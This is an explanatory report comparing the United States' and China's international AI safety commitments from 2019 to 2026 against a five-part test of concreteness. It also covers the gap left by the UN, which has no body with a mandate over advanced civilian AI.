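# US and Chinese international commitments on AI safety, and the gap left by the United Nations

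## What counts as a concrete commitment on AI safety?

International commitments on AI safety are promises that governments make, to each other or to the world, about preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The harm may come from accidents, misuse or a loss of human control over AI systems, whether civilian or military. At the end of 2021 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had both endorsed general principles on AI, including the G20 AI Principles, but they had no AI agreement with each other. No United Nations (UN) body had a mandate over advanced civilian AI. (Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems of a given time.) In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. How much any such commitment matters depends on exactly what a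 government has undertaken to do, which is often hard to tell from the title or the signing ceremony.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) surveys the dangers of AI. The nations that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in England mandated the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the think tank IISD, lists the report's three categories of risk. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and possible loss of control. Systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market, are more a matter for economic policy than for AI safety. Military use adds the problem of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

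The question centres on the United States and China because they are "far ahead of everyone else", as the research group Epoch AI puts it in *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Compute is the processing power, measured in chips or arithmetic operations, that trains and runs AI systems.

Analysts disagree about how far apart American and Chinese AI models are. On an index of model capabilities, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since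 a small difference in score can represent months of work. In November 2026 Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, still put the American lead at six to nine months. By any of these estimates, a limit on advanced AI that left out either country would not cover some of the world's most capable systems.

### The forms a promise can take

A binding text creates duties under international law. International lawyers call any such agreement between states a treaty, but the term is narrower in American law. As the Congressional Research Service (2015) explains, the United States can bind itself either by a treaty, which goes to the Senate, or by an executive agreement, which does not. It can also make a nonlegal agreement, which contains only political commitments.

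Most diplomacy on new technology produces non-binding statements, in which governments say what they intend to do without taking on a legal duty. In a political declaration, a group of states endorses a common position and sometimes a list of practices. Principles are more general. They describe how governments or companies should behave and usually leave each state to decide what that requires in practice. A summit statement records what leaders agreed to say at that meeting, and may include only one sentence on AI among dozens on trade and security. A unilateral pledge is one government's announcement about its own conduct. It needs no negotiation, and the government can usually withdraw it without other states' consent.

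A text's wording usually indicates whether it is legally binding. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, the United States explained that it keeps "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. It avoids calling non-binding texts agreements, and many other states do the same. Drafters who want to avoid creating legal duties typically write "will" instead of "shall".

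Non-binding texts can still matter a good deal at home. In 2022 Congress amended the law on reporting international agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, the Secretary of State must now also send Congress the text of "qualifying non-binding instruments", which include any instrument likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. A serious understanding with China on AI would presumably qualify.

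However, the United States considers a non-binding text inadequate for some purposes, such as giving personnel privileges and immunities on another state's territory. These protections generally have no legal force without a binding arrangement. Foreign inspectors would want them, so a promise that depends on on-site inspection will probably need a binding text.

### Why legal force is not the same as concreteness

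Legal force is only one of the ways these forms differ, so it is not enough to rank them with treaties at the top and summit statements at the bottom. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties of an international rule. Obligation is how legally binding the rule is. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is the authority that states give third parties to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

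The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was a binding treaty, but most of its substantive promises were worded as general statements or even exhortations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, was explicitly not binding, yet Abbott and colleagues class it among the more precise texts. For example, its signatories undertook to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops.

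The United States similarly said in its submission to the International Law Commission that the fact a text is non-binding "establishes only what it is not".

Vague treaties can still be useful. Two years after the Vienna Convention, governments added the Montreal Protocol, with detailed and binding rules on ozone-depleting substances. Abbott and colleagues don't consider more legalization inherently better, and they note that softer arrangements are common where states contest the norms and guard their autonomy. A general text may be the only one available, or the first step to a stronger one, but it is not a promise to do anything specific.

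### The five-part test

A concrete commitment is a promise that passes most of the following test:

1. **Party.** The text names who makes the promise: a state, a ministry, a company.
2. **Act.** The party undertakes to do, or to refrain from, something specific.
3. **Date or threshold.** There is a deadline, or a measurable line at which the duty begins.
4. **Observation.** Others have some way to see whether the party has done it.
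5. **Cost.** A breach has consequences for the party that commits it.

A pledge that "states should develop AI responsibly" would have none of the five parts. If two named governments promised to notify each other 30 days before anyone on their territory trained a model with more than a stated amount of compute, the promise would have three parts: a party, an act, and a date and threshold, which together count as one. That is enough to count as concrete. But if neither government could detect an unannounced training run, each would have to trust the other to keep the promise. The count is therefore a crude measure, because it also matters which parts are missing.

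The five criteria do not include legal force, for the reasons above. They also leave out ambition, because a government could make a concrete promise to do something trivial. The test also excludes whether the party keeps its word. Abbott and colleagues exclude compliance from their definition of legalization because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization improves compliance, and the same reasoning applies to concreteness.

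### Two yardsticks from outside AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with both the United States and China as members, passes all five parts. Under Article I, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces in *CWC Text Excerpts*, each State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. Each party must submit its declarations within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for it, according to the text on the University of Oslo's site. Parties have ten years from entry into force to destroy existing stocks, according to a summary on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu.

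The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does most of the verification, which means checking that parties keep to an agreement. Its inspectors routinely visit the facilities that the treaty covers. They can also carry out challenge inspections, at short notice, of any facility on a member's territory if another member doubts that member's compliance. OPCW's *Article I* page also describes a procedure for consultation and clarification when such doubts arise.

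Article XII allows sanctions against states that breach the treaty. If a state ignores a request from the OPCW's Executive Council to correct a breach, the conference of all members may restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty. Members can bring especially grave cases to the UN. According to *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the sanctions are meant to restore compliance as soon as possible.

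Even so, states have missed the Convention's deadlines. The United States and Russia both obtained extensions to April 2012, the latest date it allowed, and both missed that too. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. States can still be late in meeting a concrete commitment, but because the Convention set a date and inspectors were on site, nobody could dispute that these two were.

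The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a much lighter instrument. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it grew out of an American proposal in 1968, after several collisions and unsafe flybys between the two navies. Its rules, as listed by the Federation of American Scientists, are specific enough for a ship's captain to follow. Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Both sides must tell ships when submarines are exercising nearby and give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger navigation or flight.

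The agreement has no inspectors and hardly needs them, because each side's crews can see the other's conduct at sea. The two sides exchange information about incidents through naval attachés in their capitals, and delegations meet every year to review compliance. The U.S. Navy (2018) reported one such meeting with the Russian navy in Moscow in July 2018, decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

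The agreement's weakest part is its lack of a formal penalty for violations, though offenders sometimes faced consequences. In April 1980 the United States alleged six Soviet violations in eight days in the Barents Sea and protested to the Soviet naval attaché. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review meeting, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). In an account from the U.S. Naval Institute, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. The navies kept these meetings out of the press, which probably made such an admission easier.

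The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a standard example of a confidence-building measure, a modest step between rivals that is meant to prevent misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build or deploy. Other examples are hotlines and advance notifications. The agreement's success is less certain than its reputation suggests. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the first decade, though relations between the superpowers were also easier for much of that time. The Wuhan University historian Yuan Zhang, who used American records of the negotiation, was more skeptical in *Beyond Competition*. He argues that both governments cared more about their other strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". It still counts as concrete on the five-part test because it has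 clear parties, acts and notice periods, and a workable form of observation, although the penalty for a breach is only informal.

### Where states make such promises

Six international bodies and forums come up repeatedly in the diplomacy of AI:

- The **UN General Assembly** gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote, and its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations.
- The **UN Security Council** has 15 members and can take decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.
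- **UNESCO** is the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and it adopts standards that its members may choose to follow.
- The **CCW**, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons.
- The **OECD** is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States but not China.
- The **G20** is a forum of large economies to which both countries belong.

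The G20 and the CCW work by consensus, so any participating state can block a text by objecting. Negotiators often reach agreement by removing whatever the most reluctant government will not accept, and dates, thresholds and inspections are obvious candidates for removal. The General Assembly can vote to adopt a resolution over US or Chinese objections, but it cannot oblige either country to carry it out. The Security Council could impose binding obligations, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

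## What have the US and China signed with other countries?

By the end of 2021, the United States had endorsed three international texts on civilian AI: the OECD AI Principles, the G20 AI Principles and the founding statement of the Global Partnership on AI. China had endorsed only one of them, the G20 principles. China also joined UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, when the United States was not a UNESCO member. Both countries had accepted guiding principles on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2019. Governments have produced about a dozen more texts since 2021, three of which both countries have signed.

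### The texts of 2019 and 2020

On 22 May 2019, the OECD's governing Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles apply to anyone who plays an active role in developing or running AI, and cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. Its five recommendations for governments include investing in research and helping workers through the transition to AI.

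OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but the organisation expects adherents to do their best to carry them out. One of its committees must report to the Council on implementation, which gives outsiders some view of what governments have done. The United States adhered as a member. The OECD also invites non-members to adhere, but China, a non-member, was not among the 47 adherents counted in May 2024 (OECD, 2024).

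China accepted most of the same wording a few weeks later. On 8 and 9 June 2019, trade and digital ministers from every G20 member met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached AI principles to their statement. The G20 (2019) drew these from the OECD text and described them as non-binding. China thereby endorsed a clause under which AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", so the OECD's language can hardly have been wholly unacceptable to it.

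The G20 ministers gave weaker support to the part of the OECD text about governments' own conduct. They "supported" the principles, which mostly concern companies and other AI actors, but only "took note of" the recommendations, which concern governments. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a text acknowledges that it exists without endorsing it.

Clause 1.4, the safety clause, calls for AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Two more paragraphs call on AI actors to keep systems traceable and to apply "a systematic risk management approach" at each stage.

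This clause does badly on the five-part test:

- **Party.** The main sentence has no responsible party, and the other paragraphs refer only to "AI actors". No government promises anything.
- **Act.** Risk management is an act of a kind, but the clause does not define what would be enough. "Unreasonable" leaves the standard to whoever is judging.
- **Date or threshold.** There is none.
- **Observation.** Nobody has to report, and nobody has the task of checking.
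- **Cost.** There is no penalty for ignoring the clause.

On a generous reading, the clause meets half of one part of the test. G20 digital ministers returned to it in 2020 under Saudi Arabia's presidency. In their declaration, which Eye of Riyadh published, each government committed "to advance the G20 AI Principles, in accordance with national priorities". This sentence does identify who is making the commitment, but a government could do nothing and say that its priorities lay elsewhere.

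The OECD made its own safety clause more specific in 2024. The revised clause calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. This comes closer to addressing loss of control over advanced AI than anything in the G20's 2019 text. The United States supported the revision as an OECD member, while China had no part in it.

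The Global Partnership on AI was partly a response to China. France and Canada had promoted it as a forum where governments and experts would work together on responsible AI. The first Trump administration initially refused to join, but did so in May 2020. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), officials had apparently concluded that staying out would give China too much influence. In an Associated Press interview carried in Daily Excelsior's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties.

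Fourteen countries and the European Union issued the founding statement of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020) on 15 June 2020. They promised to support the development of AI in line with human rights and "our shared democratic values", and said they looked forward to working with other interested countries. China never joined. In 2024 the partnership merged its work into the OECD's.

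### The AI summits

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. The US, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

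The declaration was unusually direct about the danger, but its promises were modest. The only one that named both a specific action and a date was the promise to meet again. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. The group included the United States but not China.

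China took part in the ministers' session at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the resulting statement, and it does not appear to have given a detailed reason. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed it. They set out to identify the thresholds at which the risks from an advanced AI model would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Although the governments expressed an ambition rather than a firm promise, the statement was closer to a concrete commitment than the Bletchley text because it included a fairly specific task and a target date.

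The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them, including several large American developers and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the French summit. Each framework would set thresholds above which the company considered a model's risks intolerable. A company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. The companies could set their own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the pledge.

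The two powers switched positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, where about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance came closest to giving a reason in his speech there. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

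The Paris statement did not include the proposals on risk thresholds from Seoul. It contained no limit on advanced AI that the United States could object to, so its refusal to sign probably had more to do with the new administration's general view of international AI governance than with any particular duty.

A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune (2026) reported that observers expected the text on Friday and that it came out late on Saturday, 21 February. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers at that point. The official list on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade has 87 countries, including China and the United States, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi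 adopts declaration* (2026) later put the total at more than 90.

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) places very few demands on its participants. They "take note of" or "recognize" a series of initiatives, almost all described as "voluntary". The passage on secure and trusted AI refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and a collection of shared technical resources. The declaration does not mention catastrophic harm, which the US and Chinese governments had acknowledged at Bletchley. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the meeting as a decisive turn from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI.

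China's endorsement is also weak evidence of its interest in the process. Time reported that China, which it called India's strategic adversary, was "all but absent" from the summit, and that the event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. The declaration's repeated references to national sovereignty and voluntary action probably made it acceptable to both the US and China.

### The conferences on military AI

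The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Each conference produced a non-binding text. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a Singapore institute, records that the United States and China both endorsed the "Call to Action" at The Hague in 2023, only the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed "Pathways to Action" at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

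*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report from A Coruña carried by Dawn, instead describes around 60 nations, "excluding China", as endorsing a blueprint at the first two conferences. The report seems to merge two texts, since Reuters had counted China among the signatories at The Hague in 2023.

The first text mainly invited states to develop national frameworks and principles for military AI. The 2024 blueprint had a more specific provision calling for human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Asked about China's refusal, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that a Chinese delegation had explained the country's principles at the conference, and pointed to China's own initiative on AI governance. She did not criticise any clause of the blueprint.

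The nuclear provision alone was probably not an insurmountable problem, since two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed at a bilateral meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2026 text has 20 principles. According to Dawn, they include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States would also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves each state free to decide what to withhold. RSIS compared the text with the five core recommendations of an expert commission set up by the REAIM process, and found only two of them. The text lacked a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

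Just 35 of the 85 countries at the REAIM conference initially signed its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). By July, Spain's official list had grown to 45 countries, still without the United States or China. The signatories include Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

The reasons for the two refusals are unclear. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate talked about openness, mutual learning and practical cooperation. It also relays a *Beijing Daily* reporter's view that the United States refused for "multiple strategic considerations", but this is a Chinese interpretation, not an American statement. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. RSIS also mentions the dispute over Greenland,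 and thinks the process lost momentum when the conference was delayed from 2025 to 2026.

The United States announced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the first REAIM conference in February 2023, and issued a revised version with other states that November. Endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence military uses of AI, and that militaries should test systems rigorously and be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. These practices are fairly specific, but the declaration has no deadlines or inspections, and each state decides how to apply it.

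The February draft also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version, which other governments helped revise, left it out. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. China had neither endorsed it nor helped draft it.

### A European treaty and a Chinese organisation

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States took part in the negotiations as an observer and signed the convention on the first day.

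According to the treaty's October 2026 status list, the Council of Europe convention had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States has not ratified it, so it is not yet bound by it. China has not signed and cannot yet do so. Until the convention enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the European Union and the other states that helped negotiate it can sign, and China did not take part in the negotiations.

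The convention would require its parties to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. Each party would also have to report to the others on what it had done, within two years of joining and periodically after that. This reporting duty is a concrete commitment because it specifies who must do what by when, and it gives other governments some way to observe compliance. However, it is much weaker than a limit on what anyone may build.

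The exemptions matter more for AI safety. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all advanced AI. Norway and the European Union have declared that they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has said that it will take "other appropriate measures". If the United States ratified, it could also choose the second, looser option.

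China's alternative began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a unilateral position paper that Xi announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI, an evident reference to American policy. It sets no deadline and includes no monitoring, and there was nothing for the United States to sign.

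In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang went further and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that he warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" and urged delegates, many of them from developing countries, to join China in building a more inclusive system. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that officials were still preparing the organization in June 2026, when China said all parties were welcome to join.

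Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the ceremony, but the organisation operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

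China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A few days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first of them to approve the agreement. The organisation was not yet fully operational.

The agreement is a treaty, but its known provisions mostly set up an organisation. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent body in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary includes no thresholds, inspections or limits for advanced AI. The agreement may become the basis for more detailed rules, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did, but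 EconoTimes reports that the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in developing countries.

The United States is not a member of the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kratsios, who by then directed the White House's science and technology office, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Some of the organisation's supporters also contrast it with American policy. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), for example, presents a choice between a Chinese path of open-source, inclusive development and an American one centred on export controls.

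### The record so far

| Date | Text | US | China | Binding? | Most specific duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Yes | No | No | Promote and implement the principles |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Yes | Yes | No | AI actors should manage risk systematically |
| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI, founding statement | Yes | No | No | Support responsible AI |
| **End of 2021** | **———** | **———** | **———** | **———** | **———** |
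| Feb 2023 | REAIM Call to Action | Yes | Yes | No | Invitation to develop national frameworks for military AI |
| Feb 2023, revised Nov | Political Declaration on military AI | Yes | No | No | Be able to deactivate systems that misbehave |
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | No | Yes (sole author) | No | Test and assess AI by level of risk |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | No | Meet again in 2024 |
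| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | No | No | Aim to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | No | Yes, but not in force | Report on implementation within two years of joining |
| Sept 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | Yes | No | No | Keep human control over nuclear weapons decisions |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | No | Yes | No | None |
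| Feb 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action | No | No | No | Share information on oversight, where security allows |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | No | Yes, ratified Nov 2026 | Yes, once in force | Establish the organisation |

### Do they sign together only when a text requires little?

The United States and China have both endorsed four of these texts: the G20 principles, the first REAIM text, the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi Declaration. All four are non-binding, and none contains a concrete commitment to make AI safer. So far, the two countries have signed the same text only when it required little of them. The two General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI that they both supported in 2024 also required little of them.

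This record can't show how the two governments would respond to a demanding agreement on AI safety, because nobody has yet offered one to both. Nearly every text in the table requires little. The Council of Europe convention has the firmest duties, but China had no opportunity to sign it.

Even undemanding texts can be rejected. The United States refused the Paris statement and then endorsed a similar one in New Delhi. In 2026, both the United States and China rejected a REAIM text that required little more than the one they had accepted in 2023. Who governed in Washington and the state of US alliances seem to explain these decisions better than the wording does.

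China's conduct in 2024 fits the hypothesis better. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration and the first REAIM text, but it declined to sign their successors, which added a target date for risk thresholds and a provision on nuclear weapons. However, both successors came from conferences in South Korea, an American ally, while China was promoting its own initiative, which could also explain why it declined. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

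Bletchley comes closest to an exception. It is the only one of the four joint texts in which the two governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the summit had verifiable results. Governments met again in Seoul within seven months, and the scientific assessment they mandated at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. The summit committed both countries to a shared study of the danger, but not to any limits on the systems that might cause it.

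## What did the UN leave undone on civilian AI?

Most of the texts that the United States and China have signed came from groups and summits that included only some countries. The UN is the obvious source of rules that would apply to everyone. By the end of 2021, it had produced three broad reports that touched on AI and one recommendation on the ethics of AI. But no UN body had a mandate to set safety rules for advanced AI, to monitor whether developers and governments followed them, or to enforce them. That was still true in December 2026, although the UN had by then created a scientific panel and a forum open to every government.

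### What existed at the end of 2021

In July 2018 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Its June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, covered topics from internet access to cybersecurity. On AI, the report recommended that people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. It also offered three alternative models for global cooperation: a stronger version of the UN's existing Internet Governance Forum, a "distributed" set of separate networks, and a "digital commons".

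Guterres responded on 11 June 2020 with the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020). He acknowledged "a gap in international coordination, collaboration and governance" on AI and described three shortcomings:

- Developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums on AI.
- There were more than 160 sets of AI principles around the world, and no common platform to bring them together.
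- Public authorities needed more expertise to oversee AI and to use it well.

None of these is about the danger from the most capable systems. The AI section of the United Nations roadmap mentions autonomous weapons and deepfakes as threats but does not discuss loss of human control over civilian AI.

Guterres's main remedy was an advisory body on AI that would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups to offer guidance and share good practice. He did not establish it until October 2023, 40 months after proposing it, and its 39 members served in a personal capacity. The UN had no permanent technology envoy until June 2022, which may explain part of the delay. When the body first met, ChatGPT was almost a year old and the Bletchley summit was days away.

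In September 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his programme for the future of the UN. It proposed that governments agree a Global Digital Compact at a Summit of the Future in 2023, though the summit was not held until 2024. AI was a small part of this plan. The compact could promote regulation to keep AI in line with shared global values.

The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the agency's member states adopted in November 2021, was the most specific of the four texts. It advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and calls for ethical impact assessments. On the five-part test, it has a party (the member states) and several acts. It also has some observation, because members report periodically on what they have done. It has no thresholds for advanced AI and no consequence for ignoring it.

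The United States had no vote on the text because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, but the second Trump administration announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### Why nobody had the mandate

The UN had nothing for advanced civilian AI like the rules, inspectors and sanctions of the Chemical Weapons Convention. UNESCO could make recommendations, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, could publish voluntary technical standards. The Security Council could have gone further if it had judged AI a threat to international peace, but it did not hold a formal meeting on AI until July 2023.

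The gap arose partly because each UN agency approached AI from its own field. UNESCO worked on ethics, the ITU on standards and the World Health Organization on medical uses, while states discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW. None of this work covered loss of control over a general-purpose system. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN bodies' mandates on AI often clash. As donor money shrinks, agencies fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own while weakening those of other agencies.

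The United States and China were not asking for a regulator either. The United States preferred to work with other democracies through the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. China was more willing to work through UN bodies but does not appear to have proposed that any of them supervise Chinese developers.

AI safety also seemed less urgent in 2021 than it does now. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), only five delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate in 2022. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned it. This interest has not produced a mandate, so the powers' reluctance was probably the more important obstacle.

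### One institution or several?

A new agency was not obviously the answer in 2020, when Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to consider the question in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*

One argument for a central institution is efficiency. Governments, especially poor ones, struggle to send experts to dozens of meetings, and separate bodies may duplicate each other's work. A central body would also have more political weight. If well designed, it could discourage forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give it the result it wants. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and its allies moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's specialised agency into trade negotiations, where they had more leverage.

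But a central institution may be slow, and a badly designed one may be very hard for its members to repair. Strict rules also make governments less willing to join. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept many of its obligations weak, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Separate bodies can specialise and adapt to each other, and when one is deadlocked, governments can sometimes make progress by turning to another.

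Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist and recommended monitoring whether the separate institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate.

For limits on advanced AI, the trade-off between breadth and depth seems the most important of these considerations. The United States and China have 90% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). A strict agreement between them would therefore achieve more than a treaty joined by every country except those two. Wide membership matters more for sharing evidence or responding to misuse, which can happen anywhere. Oweke makes a case for breadth in *Who is accountable when AI goes global*,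 arguing that the patchwork of AI standards can itself create or worsen harms across borders and that a central coordinating mechanism could reduce them.

### The texts of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and China supported the resolution. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, with American support, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. That resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a mild reference to policies such as American export controls.

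The Biden administration used its resolution to seek broad support for its language on safety, and China used its resolution to present itself as the champion of countries with little AI of their own. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI.

In September 2024 the advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Only the seven members of the G7 had taken part in all of them, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had taken part in none.

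The Secretary-General's advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a small AI office within the UN. It considered an international AI agency but chose not to recommend one yet. Its proposals therefore included no institution that could monitor, verify and enforce, though it said governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

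That same month, governments accepted two of the proposals, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, both came from the advisory body's report and were included in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The advisory body had modelled the panel on existing bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation.

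### What governments created in 2025

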